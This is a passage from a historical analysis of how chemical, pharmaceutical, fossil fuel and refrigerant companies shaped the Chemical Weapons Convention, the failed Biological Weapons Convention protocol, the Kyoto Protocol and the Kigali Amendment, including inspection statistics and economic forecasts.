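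Bruce Merrifield, a former assistant secretary of commerce, warned that the treaty would "open the floodgates" to industrial espionage, which he said already cost the country between $25 billion and $100 billion a year. He did not estimate how much inspectors would add. Wayne Spears, who owned a plastic pipe fittings company with 1,100 employees, said he was holding back a large expansion because he did not know what he would have to report. Later in the hearing, Biden said Spears had no need to worry because plastics makers were exempt. Biden was right about declarations and routine inspections, but challenge inspections can take place anywhere.

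Other opponents also misjudged what the treaty required. The refining company Ultramar Diamond Shamrock expected to spend up to $500,000 a year reporting chemicals such as chlorine and ammonia, which are not on the treaty's schedules. The company admitted in its letter to the committee that it did not thoroughly understand the treaty.

The two sides disagreed on how many companies the treaty would affect. Helms said at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000. The White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention put the number at about 2,000 in *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Congress's researchers had estimated more than 11,000 plants in 1993. Exemptions for oil refineries, explosives, plastics and fermentation probably explain much of the drop, and Biden accused the critics of using old numbers. About 1,800 of the 2,000 companies would only have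 to file a short annual form giving a plant's location and rough level of production. About 140 would have to make fuller declarations and could expect routine inspections.

Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, was the most useful witness on small firms. He said the paperwork was "not unduly burdensome," which undercut much of what Kearns had argued. He objected to the inspectors, because Dixie, unlike a maker of bulk chemicals, used methods it had developed itself, which an inspector could learn by standing beside a reactor. On this account, a company's risk from inspections depended more on what it made than on its size.

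Biden considerably understated the chance of an inspection when he told Johnson it was about the same as his chance of winning the lottery. The treaty capped inspections of American plants at 20 a year, and by 1997 the estimated number of plants sharing that cap had fallen to about 1,900. If every plant were equally likely to be picked, Dixie could expect an inspection about once every 95 years, and would have roughly a one in four chance of at least one in 30 years. For a company that depended on a few secret processes, one inspection might be enough to expose them. The Commerce Department answered that it would meet with the company beforehand and agree on what inspectors should not see.

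Both sides claimed to speak for small business. The White House Working Group's *Business backs the CWC* quoted the National Federation of Independent Business, which denied opposing the treaty and did not expect its members to be affected. Kearns replied, fairly, that those members were mostly luncheonettes and insurance agencies. The support of the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association is better evidence, because its 260 members were typically small chemical companies. But an association's endorsement can hide disagreement, even inside one firm. Sterling Chemicals' president wrote to Helms that giving foreign inspectors nearly unlimited access to the company's process data was "not acceptable," although another senior Sterling executive had just signed Webber's letter in favor of the treaty.

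On April 24 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. It is hard to say how many of those votes the industry won. Dole endorsed the treaty just before the vote, and Senator Chuck Hagel said at the hearing that national security mattered far more to him than commerce. Still, the companies with the most plants to inspect lobbied for the ban, whereas chemists had lobbied against one in 1926. In Remillard (1997), *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*, an association executive describes senators' surprise that the chemical industry, "of all people," supported the treaty.

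### What senators wanted in return

The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval. *To the Senate of the United States* (The White House, 1997), Clinton's message of April 25, describes them as the joint work of the Senate and the administration. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, the two sides also removed five other conditions that would have kept the president from ratifying.

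Several conditions protected companies. If an employee of the OPCW, the inspecting agency, deliberately leaks an American firm's secrets and causes it financial harm, the United States must withhold half its annual contribution until the agency lifts that person's immunity or the matter is settled. This partly made up for the remedy that companies had failed to get in Geneva. If an owner refuses entry, the government must get a warrant, which for a challenge inspection must be a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

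Companies had expected the treaty to lead eventually to looser export controls, and Webber confirmed that his association had joined a coalition supporting a bill to reduce them. But another of the Senate's conditions made the president certify that the treaty did not require the United States to weaken its controls.

Three further exemptions did more damage to the treaty. The first, in the 1998 law (now part of Title 22 of the U.S. Code), lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security. The convention gives members no such right. Administration officials called the clause boilerplate or said that no president would ever use it.

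The second exemption, which began as one of the Senate's conditions, forbids sending samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had told the committee about a practice inspection in which soil and water from outside a chemical plant revealed the product and some details of the process. But she also worried about inspectors taking samples secretly, which a ban on official shipments would not prevent. The ban would also keep an independent foreign laboratory from checking a suspicious result.

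The third exemption concerns mixtures. American officials and industry representatives had informally agreed with other governments that a plant should count a Schedule 3 chemical if it made up at least 30 percent of a mixture. Congress raised the threshold to 80 percent. A plant making a 50 percent solution would therefore have to declare it under the informal agreement but not under American law.

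The arms control analyst Amy Smithson argued in *Still Rudderless*, a 1999 essay, that blaming chemical lobbyists for all three would be a mistake, because the industry had asked neither Congress nor the administration to reduce the monitoring of its plants. Her account relies partly on anonymous interviews, but the details support it. The companies had already accepted 30 percent, and the presidential veto mainly protects military and intelligence sites. Her account is less clearly right about the ban on sending samples abroad, since companies had pressed in Geneva for analysis on site. The law also keeps inspectors from seeing pricing, marketing and research data unless the convention requires it, which is much closer to what companies had wanted.

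Two other countries soon told the OPCW's director that they would copy the ban on foreign analysis. The United States was also years late in declaring its chemical plants. By June 1999, inspectors had made 120 visits to commercial plants in other countries, but American companies, whose association had promised equal rules for everyone, had not yet had to admit inspectors. According to Smithson, Italy, China, France and Germany threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until the United States filed its declaration.

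### Inspections now

The convention has 193 members. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the members' declared stockpiles, and industry inspections now make up most of the agency's inspection work. The table uses 2024 figures from OPCW (2025), and the average gap between visits is calculated from them.

| Class of plant | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average gap between visits |
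|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

The total of 200 was below the 241 inspections the agency carried out each year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic, and has not fully recovered. The UK government called for a return to 241 in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

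None of the 2024 inspections left inspectors uncertain about whether a plant was complying. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors asked for more information in the declarations. They took samples in only six. The paperwork has more problems than the plants do. When one member exports listed chemicals to another, both may have to report it, and for about 70 percent of the larger transfers the two reports disagreed. Most of these discrepancies are probably clerical, but with so many, a real diversion would be hard to spot.

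Trade secrets seem to have been safer than Johnson feared. No well-documented case has emerged of an inspector passing a company's process to a competitor, though a company might never trace a leak or might keep quiet about one. The OPCW's best-known confidentiality breach, which it investigated in 2019 and 2020, involved two former inspectors and an alleged gas attack in Syria, not a chemical company. Part of the protection comes from a rule, pushed by Germany, France and Japan, that lets host governments copy inspectors' notebooks at the end of a visit. Smithson criticized the rule, arguing that it would make inspectors hesitate to write down their suspicions.

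No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called it "uncharted territory." The OPCW received no requests in 2024, and in July 2025 it was still reporting on its preparations (*Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025). It investigated chemical attacks in Syria through special missions instead. So far, events have supported neither the fear of challenge inspections that dominated the 1997 hearing nor the hope that they would catch cheaters at undeclared sites.

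### A partner that wants a narrow agency

ICCA, the world body of chemical trade associations, requires its members to support the convention. It runs a joint steering committee with the OPCW and describes the industry as the agency's partner as well as a subject of its inspections. When attackers in Syria used chlorine against civilians, chemical associations condemned the attacks and offered the agency technical help.

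The council has also tried to keep the agency's role narrow. In late 2016 its secretary, Cal Dooley, who also headed the American chemical association, told the treaty's members that the convention limits what the OPCW may do to build up countries' capacities. He objected to the agency's growing work on chemical safety and security, some of which, the council complained, could imply that the industry was "fundamentally unsafe" and that national regulators were not doing their job. The council had a fair point about duplication, since other international bodies already work on chemical safety, but it also had an obvious interest in avoiding another safety regulator. Dooley did not complain in that speech about inspections or leaked secrets, which had been the companies' main worries when they helped write the treaty.

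## Drug makers and fossil fuel firms resist limits, 1989 to 2001

When the Senate debated the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, drug companies joined chemical companies in supporting it. The White House list of supporters, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, included the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main trade association for American drug makers, and the Biotechnology Industry Organization. But in the same years PhRMA resisted a plan for regular inspections of its members' plants under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), because the companies worried about their secrets. Governments dropped that plan in 2001, a few months after President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Oil, coal and car companies had fought the protocol, which threatened fossil fuel companies' sales of their main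 product.

### A treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It took effect in 1975 with no means of verifying compliance, partly because many governments then saw little military use for such weapons. The Soviet Union joined and secretly built an enormous weapons program, much of it inside a nominally civilian organization. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military institute in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Iraq, which had signed the treaty, filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War.

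In January 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker 1998) describes its main elements. Countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants each year. Inspectors could investigate an alleged violation or a suspicious outbreak of disease. They might also visit declared sites without an accusation, choosing some at random. Companies objected most to these random visits.

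### Why drug companies feared visits more

Roger Majak of the Commerce Department, which had hosted ten inspections at American chemical plants, told Congress in September 2000 that secrets were harder to protect at biological plants. A company's secret could lie in the genes of a living organism, and an inspector who took a sample could grow as much of it as a competitor wanted. Majak called sampling "out of the question" in his testimony, which is part of the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001).

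Tucker reports that the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe that makes human insulin had been valued at more than $1 billion. Congress warned in a 1999 law that losing one bacterial strain during an inspection could cost a company billions, according to *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, an August 2000 article by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues.

At such values, even a remote risk of losing a strain outweighs the ordinary cost of an inspection. Government auditors found that the first American chemical companies to report their inspection costs had each spent about $6,000 to $107,000. Suppose a strain is worth $1 billion and an inspection carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing it. The expected loss is $100,000, about as much as the most expensive of those chemical inspections.

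Inspectors can also learn very little from biological equipment. Companies use the same fermenters for vaccines, antibiotics, beer and yogurt that a government would use for anthrax. An army needs tons of sarin but only a few kilograms of dried anthrax, and Tucker estimates that a 50-liter fermenter could produce that much in weeks. Even a tank full of toxin may have a legitimate use. To make a vaccine against botulinum toxin, a company first produces a large quantity of the toxin and inactivates it with formaldehyde late in the process. Inspectors who arrived before that step would have to judge what the company meant to do with the toxin.

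Biological weapons inspectors also could not rely on bookkeeping, as nuclear inspectors do, because microbes multiply during production. A crew can sterilize a modern plant in a few hours. Industry officials told the trade reporter Seachrist that a cheater with advance notice could flush the system with bleach, which made scheduled visits useless. If so, a visit could not clear an honest company either, and Majak thought the risk of a false alarm was much higher than in chemistry. Even an unfounded suspicion of making germ weapons could do lasting harm to a drug company.

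In 1994 Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an agreement among the United States, Britain and Russia. The State Department, which coordinated the visit, handled it poorly, and drug companies became warier of foreign inspectors.

Barbara Hatch Rosenberg chaired a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) working group that campaigned for the protocol. In her mid-2001 article *Allergic Reaction*, she replied that drug plants already admitted inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration and from countries that import American medicines. Those visits suggest that outsiders can inspect a drug plant without ruining its owner. But companies accept them because they need them to sell their drugs, and weapons inspections offered no similar benefit.

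### What companies asked for

In May 1996 PhRMA's executive committee endorsed the treaty's goals, and the association then set out its terms in a white paper. It wanted inspections only after an allegation that someone had broken the treaty, and only if three quarters of the protocol's governing council approved each one. It also wanted the inspected company to have the final word on what was secret.

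Under the chemical treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. PhRMA's rule would have reversed this by requiring three quarters to vote in favor. On a council of 41, the 11 members who are enough to keep an inspection from being stopped under the treaty would have been enough to block one under PhRMA's rule.

PhRMA's acceptance of challenge inspections was a smaller concession than it seemed, because its members did not expect to receive any. According to Tucker, the industry assumed that a council would never find probable cause to inspect a legitimate commercial plant. PhRMA rejected random visits, which some of its members would have received.

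The White House had done little to win PhRMA's support. American negotiators had invited the chemical industry to advise them in 1978, fourteen years before they finished the chemical weapons treaty. They largely left PhRMA out until its representatives met White House staff in September 1997 and insisted that the government develop a position. The government announced one in January 1998 without consulting PhRMA. It ruled out random visits, as PhRMA wanted, but proposed visits to clear up questions about a country's declarations. PhRMA feared that hostile governments would request these visits to harass companies or spy on them. In a position paper that July, quoted in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*, PhRMA also warned that inspections would add regulatory costs and so affect the price of medicines.

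PhRMA had moved somewhat by August 2000, when members of its bioweapons subcommittee and members of Rosenberg's group co-wrote the article by Klotz and colleagues. Both sides supported annual declarations and challenge investigations. They also agreed that American law should let a plant's managers, rather than the government, decide what inspectors could see, and should give companies a say in declarations about their plants. They still disagreed about visits without an accusation, which FAS considered essential. In the terms used for other industries, PhRMA was co-writing most of the protocol while resisting the part that would have brought inspectors into its members' plants most often.

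Most European governments, led by Britain, wanted random visits, as did Australia, Canada and South Africa. Japan sided with the United States. In May 1998 Britain held a meeting in Brussels to explain the draft to European industry. Dando's *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol* reports an estimate from that meeting that each EU country would probably have to declare tens of sites rather than hundreds. The draft at that stage exempted plants that made only products such as soap, food or drink.

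According to Rosenberg, European drug and biotechnology companies helped their governments develop policies that supported the protocol, and many of them belonged to the same multinationals as American firms. Their help doesn't show that they wanted inspections, and American companies, as the world leaders, had more secrets to lose. But a multinational would hardly worry about protecting a microbe in New Jersey and not in Britain. The way each government treated its industry probably explains part of the difference between the European and American companies' positions.

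### Trial visits

During the negotiations, other countries reported 12 trial visits, half of which involved more than one country or foreign observers. According to Rosenberg, the countries concluded from all 12 that visits without an accusation would increase confidence in compliance and that companies could protect confidential information. But most of the governments that ran these trials already favored visits, and a visit to a willing host cannot show how a determined cheater would behave. The trials are better evidence that visits were safe for companies than that they would expose a weapons program.

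The United States contributed no official report of a trial, although the Defense Department had held one at an American vaccine plant in October 1995. The department told Congress that the trial had highlighted the "unique challenges" of biological technology. The 1999 law ordered more trials, but a year later the department was still planning the first of these.

American experience with chemical inspections was also fairly reassuring. Auditors interviewed seven chemical companies that had been inspected, and all seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets. The Defense Department knew of no leak of sensitive information from 270 inspections and monitoring visits at its sites. PhRMA declined an invitation to testify at the September 2000 hearing, so it did not answer this evidence there. The chairman, Representative Christopher Shays, said he hoped the industry would overcome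 its "timidity."

Iraq provided some evidence that inspectors could detect a weapons program. United Nations inspectors checked import records and found that Iraq could not account for 17 tons of the material used to feed bacteria, which strongly suggested large-scale weapons production. But the Security Council had imposed the inspectors' powers on a defeated country, and no government would have accepted similar powers in the protocol.

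After negotiations on the protocol had ended, some people in the industry rejected the claim that inspectors could not do their job without exposing trade secrets. CSIS (2004), a report from a Washington research center, describes how more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers designed trial inspections to test that claim.

### What the 2001 draft gave companies

In March 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, issued a compromise text. It exempted most drug plants from declaration and required no confidential information from the rest. On random or clarification visits, the host country would control inspectors' access, and inspectors could not take samples, which removed the most direct way of stealing a strain. At American insistence, the purpose of random visits had narrowed from confirming that declarations were accurate to "increasing confidence"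 that they were consistent.

Visits would also have been rare. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, calculated that inspectors would randomly visit about 3.6 percent of declared sites a year, assuming 2,500 sites worldwide. That is 90 visits a year, or about one every 28 years for an average site. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention planned to visit Schedule 3 plants, which make common industrial chemicals, about twice as often.

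PhRMA did not get everything it had asked for. The draft kept random and clarification visits, and it gave the host government, not the company, the final decision on access. A determined observer might also have learned about a company's business without taking a sample. The American delegation argued that a plant's total capacity could reveal the size of a company's market, and that the layout of its equipment could show how it kept costs down. Still, the draft required less of drug companies than the chemical treaty, which PhRMA had supported, required of chemical companies.

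### The American rejection

When negotiators met again in July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries wanted to use Tóth's text as the basis for an agreement, according to Pearson and colleagues. On July 25 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States could not support the text "even with changes."

In his speech, printed in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001), Mahley argued that the chemical treaty's approach did not work for biology. He said that thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites might be relevant, and that no list of them could be kept current. Inspectors would see a small sample of the few sites that countries declared, mostly in countries unlikely to be building weapons. He also said the draft put business secrets and American biodefense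 work at risk, and he objected to other countries' attempts to use the talks to weaken export controls.

Ten months earlier, in September 2000, Mahley had been more confident that secrets could be protected. In written testimony quoted by Rosenberg, he said that the effect on American facilities "should be manageable" and that negotiators expected to protect biological secrets as well as chemical ones. The draft did not become harsher for companies after that, but the administration changed. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the new administration's review found 37 problems with the draft. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion, but Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, wrote that it would have "embraced" the protocol.

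Most delegations saw no point in continuing without the United States. They could not agree on a final report because they disagreed over whether it should blame Washington. The convention still has no formal verification system.

### How far drug companies caused the failure

Mahley cited concerns about proprietary information as a reason the United States rejected verification for the BWC, but this was one of several reasons and probably not the decisive one. Short accounts usually attribute the rejection to these concerns, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) does.

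Companies helped weaken the draft. PhRMA wanted fewer visits and more control over access, American negotiators pressed for both, and the US government then complained that the resulting text would not catch cheaters. If PhRMA had supported the protocol as strongly as chemical companies supported the chemical weapons treaty, the Clinton administration might have acted earlier and asked for more.

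But US agencies had their own reasons to want weak inspections. Tucker describes a three-year deadlock in which the Defense, Energy and Commerce departments opposed random visits while the White House's National Security Council wanted stronger inspections. The deadlock ended in January 1998 because of a confrontation with Iraq, months after PhRMA had asked for a decision. Even then, the United States played a small part in the drafting. Pearson and colleagues count 16 American working papers out of more than 450, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa.

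The Defense Department and the CIA also had secrets. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had made and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada with commercial equipment. Officials regarded this as defensive research, but other governments might have called it a violation. Under a strong protocol, the United States might have had to declare such work or explain why it had not.

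Mahley's speech is the best evidence against blaming the drug companies. If trade secrets had been the main obstacle, the United States could have asked for more protection, and countries that had already made many concessions might well have agreed. Instead, Mahley said that no change could make the draft work. Rosenberg, a critic of the administration, thought officials had encouraged companies to object and then used the objections "as a shield" for concerns they did not want to discuss.

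Other governments were also content to see the talks fail. *The Limits of Modest Progress*, published by the Arms Control Association, describes hard-line developing countries as no keener on a protocol than the United States appeared to be. Drug companies helped weaken the text and slow the American government, but the Bush administration would probably have rejected the protocol even without them.

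### The coalition against Kyoto

Fossil fuel companies had much more money at stake than drug companies, which could admit inspectors and go on selling the same drugs. Burning coal, oil or gas always produces carbon dioxide, the main greenhouse gas, and in the 1990s companies had no practical way to capture most of it. A cap on emissions therefore limited how much fuel they could sell. Coal companies sold little besides coal, unlike DuPont, for which CFCs had been a small part of the business.

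In 1989 oil, coal, power, car and chemical companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose binding limits. Its early members included Exxon, Ford, General Motors and the American arms of BP and Shell. The coalition publicly stressed how uncertain climate science was, but in 1995 its own scientific advisers wrote in a draft paper that the basic science of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied" and that the leading skeptics' theories were unconvincing. The New York Times reported in 2009 that the coalition had removed the passage about the skeptics before distributing the paper.

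By 1997 the coalition relied mainly on economic arguments. That fall it joined other business groups in a $13 million advertising campaign against the treaty that governments were about to negotiate in Kyoto, Japan. The slogan was "It's not global and it won't work," and the advertisements warned that gasoline could cost 50 cents more a gallon.

The oil industry also paid for economic studies. In *Weaponizing Economics* (2022), the historian Benjamin Franta traces a series of high estimates of the cost of reducing emissions to economists at the consultancy Charles River Associates, whom the American Petroleum Institute had hired. The economists left out the benefit of avoiding climate damage, so their studies could never have shown that a limit was worthwhile.

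Independent estimates also varied widely. In 1998 President Clinton's economic advisers expected companies to pay $14 to $23 for a permit to emit a ton of carbon. The government's Energy Information Administration estimated $67 to $348. Much of the gap came from different assumptions about how many cheap permits American companies could buy abroad. The industry's worst forecasts assumed few or none. That outcome was possible in 1998, when governments had not yet written the trading rules.

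On July 25, 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or bind industrial countries without also setting commitments for developing ones in the same period. The resolution had no legal force, but it showed that a treaty without such commitments had no chance of getting the 67 votes it needed. The big advertising campaign started two months later, so it cannot have caused this vote. The coalition had been lobbying for years, but labor unions also feared that jobs would move to countries without limits, and the resolution's main sponsor, Robert Byrd, came from the coal state of West Virginia.

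The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, required the United States to cut its emissions to 7 percent below the 1990 level by 2008 to 2012. It set no limits for China, India or other developing countries. Clinton's government signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and Bush rejected it in March 2001. Three months later, in notes for a meeting with the coalition, State Department officials wrote that Bush had rejected it "in part, based on input from you." Officials often flatter their visitors, so the notes are weak evidence of the coalition's influence. The Senate had also made ratification very unlikely four years earlier.

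### Why BP and Shell left

By the time Bush rejected the treaty, the coalition had lost many of its best-known members. BP had left by May 1997, when its chief executive, John Browne, said in a speech at Stanford University that companies should act before the link between emissions and climate was certain. DuPont also left in 1997 and Shell in 1998. Ford followed in December 1999, and DaimlerChrysler, Texaco and General Motors in early 2000. The coalition then reorganized as a group of trade associations, which let companies support it without joining. It closed in early 2002.

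*Strategic Responses to Global Climate Change* (2002), by David Levy and Ans Kolk, explains the split among BP, Shell, Exxon and Texaco mainly by where the companies had their headquarters and by their own histories. The four sold much the same products, so differences in their business do not easily explain it. BP and Shell executives lived among European politicians and customers who expected limits. Exxon had lost money on alternatives to oil in the 1970s and 1980s, and its managers doubted that such investments would ever pay. The companies' positions later moved closer together as they dealt with the same international negotiations and watched one another.

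Jonas Meckling offers a more general explanation in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (2015). A company that expects a rule to cost it money will oppose the rule if political pressure for it is weak. If the pressure is strong, the company will hedge by accepting some regulation while working to make it cheaper and to spread the cost to competitors. This is close to the support condition, with pressure in place of the probability p. Meckling's explanation fits BP and Shell, which were likely to face European limits whatever the US Senate did. It fits Ford and General Motors less well, since American limits were no more likely in 2000 than in 1997. Car makers sell to the public, and the coalition's reputation had probably become a burden to them.

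BP and Shell also sold large amounts of natural gas, which produces about half as much carbon dioxide as coal when a power plant burns it. A carbon price would hurt them less than it would hurt coal companies and might bring them new customers, as the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts.

These companies did not support every limit after leaving the coalition. BP promised to cut emissions from its own operations to 10 percent below the 1990 level by 2010, and reached the target about eight years early. But the target excluded the much larger emissions from the fuel BP sold. BP and Shell also stayed in the American Petroleum Institute, which continued to oppose Kyoto.

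### What was missing

The table compares conditions in the two failures with those for CFCs and chemical weapons. The last column covers the United States.

| Condition | CFCs | Chemical weapons | Bioweapons inspections | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute for the limited product | Yes, within several years | Not needed, since companies sold no weapons | Not needed, for the same reason | Natural gas for some companies, little for coal |
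| A credible threat of domestic law | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trade penalties for staying out | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Verification at a tolerable cost | Yes | Yes, after many trials | Disputed | Yes |

Kyoto clearly met only the verification condition. A government can calculate most of its country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel its economy burns, which it already records for tax and trade. For biological weapons, the visits in the 2001 draft would have burdened companies fairly little, but how much they would prove remained in doubt.

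Neither treaty penalized a country for staying out. Under Kyoto, an American factory could gain from its government's refusal to join, because its European competitors would pay for their emissions and it would not. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules had prevented such an advantage. In the BWC talks, India proposed ending export controls among members and restricting trade only with nonmembers. That rule might have given American drug companies a commercial reason to want the United States to join, as trade limits had done for chemical exporters. Western governments refused because they wanted to keep export controls on members they suspected of building weapons.

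American companies also had little to fear from domestic law. In 1993 business groups had helped defeat Clinton's proposed tax on the energy content of fuels, and no court was forcing the government to regulate carbon dioxide as one had forced it to act on CFCs. Nobody was proposing a national law that would open drug plants to foreign inspectors without a treaty. In both cases p, the chance of a domestic rule, was close to zero, so a company had reason to support the treaty only if it would earn more under the treaty than with no rule at all. A treaty could fail that test for a drug company facing one visit from inspectors in 28 years as easily as for a coal company facing the loss of its market. Coal and oil companies fought harder than drug companies, helping to pay for $13 million of advertising, while PhRMA turned down a chance to testify before Congress.

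## Suppliers ask for rules on HFCs and synthetic DNA, 2009 to 2026

Drug makers and most fossil fuel companies had little commercial reason to want the limits that failed in 2001, but suppliers of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) and synthetic DNA later had a commercial reason to want limits. In 2009 the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed using the Montreal Protocol to limit HFCs, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, and the largest American producers came to support the plan. In the same year, five companies that make DNA to order agreed to check their customers and the sequences those customers ordered. Several DNA companies later asked governments to make such checks compulsory for all suppliers.

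### Replacing the replacements

HFC-134a, long the standard gas in car air conditioners, has a global warming potential of 1,430, meaning that a tonne of it warms the planet as much as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) can do the same job and break down in the air within days or weeks. One HFO, HFO-1234yf, has a warming potential 99.7 percent lower than that of HFC-134a, according to McFarland in *The Montreal Protocol and Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*. Honeywell and DuPont developed it together for car makers, which needed a new gas because a 2006 European law banned HFC-134a from the air conditioners of new models.

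Patents mattered more for HFCs than they had for CFCs. By the 2010s Chinese factories were exporting large quantities of cheap HFC-134a, while American companies held important patents on HFOs. A limit on HFCs would move customers from a market with many sellers to one with few.

In 2013, Mack McFarland presented DuPont's case for the North American proposal. His calculations had helped change the company's position on CFCs in 1986. He called the science compelling and the cuts achievable, and argued that a treaty would bring consistent national rules and a predictable timetable. His slides listed a DuPont product for every main use of HFCs, though he did not mention patents.

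DuPont spun off its refrigerants business as Chemours in 2015. That year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned HFCs in some products. Two other producers, Mexichem and Arkema, sued, and Honeywell and Chemours joined the case on the agency's side. In 2017 a federal court ruled that the EPA could not use an ozone law to make companies give up gases that do not harm ozone. Honeywell and Chemours, which both still sold HFCs, unsuccessfully asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling.

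### How a falling cap rewards the new gases

In October 2016, more than 170 countries agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to bring HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Under the Kigali Amendment, most rich countries began cutting their HFC use in 2019 and must reach a cut of 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024 and have until the mid-2040s to make most of their cuts. From 2033, members may not trade HFCs with countries that have not joined.

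The cap is based on warming, so a sale uses up allowance equal to the tonnes of gas sold multiplied by the gas's warming potential. Suppose a company has a baseline of 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and sells HFC-410A, a home air conditioning refrigerant with a warming potential of 2,088. It could switch to a blend of HFOs and HFCs with a warming potential of 522. That 75 percent reduction is at the better end of the range McFarland gave.

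| Stage | Cap (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | Tonnes of HFC-410A it could sell | Tonnes of the blend it could sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 million | 4,800 | Not yet on the market |
| After a 40 percent cut | 6 million | 2,900 | 11,500 |
| After an 85 percent cut | 1.5 million | 720 | 2,900 |

After the first cut, the company could sell more than twice its original tonnage by switching to the blend. After the last cut, it could not match its original tonnage even with the blend, and it would do best selling pure HFOs, which the cap does not cover. A competitor that sells only HFC-410A would lose 85 percent of its sales. A company with good HFOs may therefore meet the support condition even without the threat of a domestic law.

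Companies that make air conditioners and refrigerators had a different reason. They wanted a single national timetable before they redesigned their products, because California and other states had written their own HFC rules after the 2017 ruling. DuPont, which by 2022 used HFCs mainly to make insulation, supported the amendment and described spending money to make its products comply with state, federal and Canadian rules (DuPont, 2022).

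### A forecast of 33,000 jobs

Supporters most often quoted figures from JMS Consulting and Inforum's *Economic Impacts of U.S. Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2018). Two trade associations commissioned it: the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute, which represents equipment makers, and the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, a lobby that DuPont had helped set up under another name in 1980 to stop limits on CFCs. One of the study's two principal investigators was Joe Steed, McFarland's colleague at DuPont in 1986.

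The forecast compared the American economy in 2027 with and without ratification. With ratification, manufacturers would employ 33,000 more people and produce $12.5 billion more a year. The researchers calculated these figures by putting assumptions about trade into a model of 352 industries. They assumed that ratification would give the United States 9.0 percent of the world export market for cooling equipment instead of 6.2 percent, and that imports would meet 36.7 percent of American demand instead of 45.2 percent. These changes improve the trade balance in equipment by about $11.5 billion, and refrigerants add $1 billion. The researchers therefore assumed the $12.5 billion trade improvement, and mostly used the model to convert it into output and jobs.

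The assumptions came largely from interviews with industry economists and a questionnaire for industry experts. One question was how much ratification would increase the American share of the world market. The listed answers ranged from "not at all" to 10 percent, with an option for some other amount, and none was a decrease. The forecast also put American demand for equipment at $76.2 billion in both cases, so it did not allow for higher prices reducing sales.

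The comparison was also out of date by the time the Senate voted in 2022, because Congress had passed a law in 2020 ordering an HFC phase-down. Pillsbury's *The Senate Ratifies the Kigali Amendment* describes the treaty's requirements as largely equivalent to that law's, so much of any gain would have come without ratification. The White House still repeated the figures of 33,000 jobs and $12.5 billion on the day of the vote, according to The New Times' *US ratifies Kigali Amendment to phase out climate super pollutants*.

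### The case against the amendment

Free-market groups such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute argued that a few companies were using the treaty to make customers buy expensive patented gases. They had a point about price, since HFO-1234yf has often cost around ten times as much as HFC-134a. JMS Consulting and Inforum replied that the refrigerant is a small part of a product's cost, that prices would fall over time, and that owners could keep repairing old equipment. But repairs also need HFCs, which become more expensive as the cap shrinks.

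The complaint about market power was strongest for cars. In 2014 the European Commission formally accused Honeywell and DuPont of limiting competition through their joint work on HFO-1234yf, which the companies denied. The complaint was weaker for supermarkets and household refrigerators, because they can use carbon dioxide or hydrocarbons, which don't depend on an HFO patent. McFarland's own slides listed both as alternatives.

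### The American law and the fight over its deadlines

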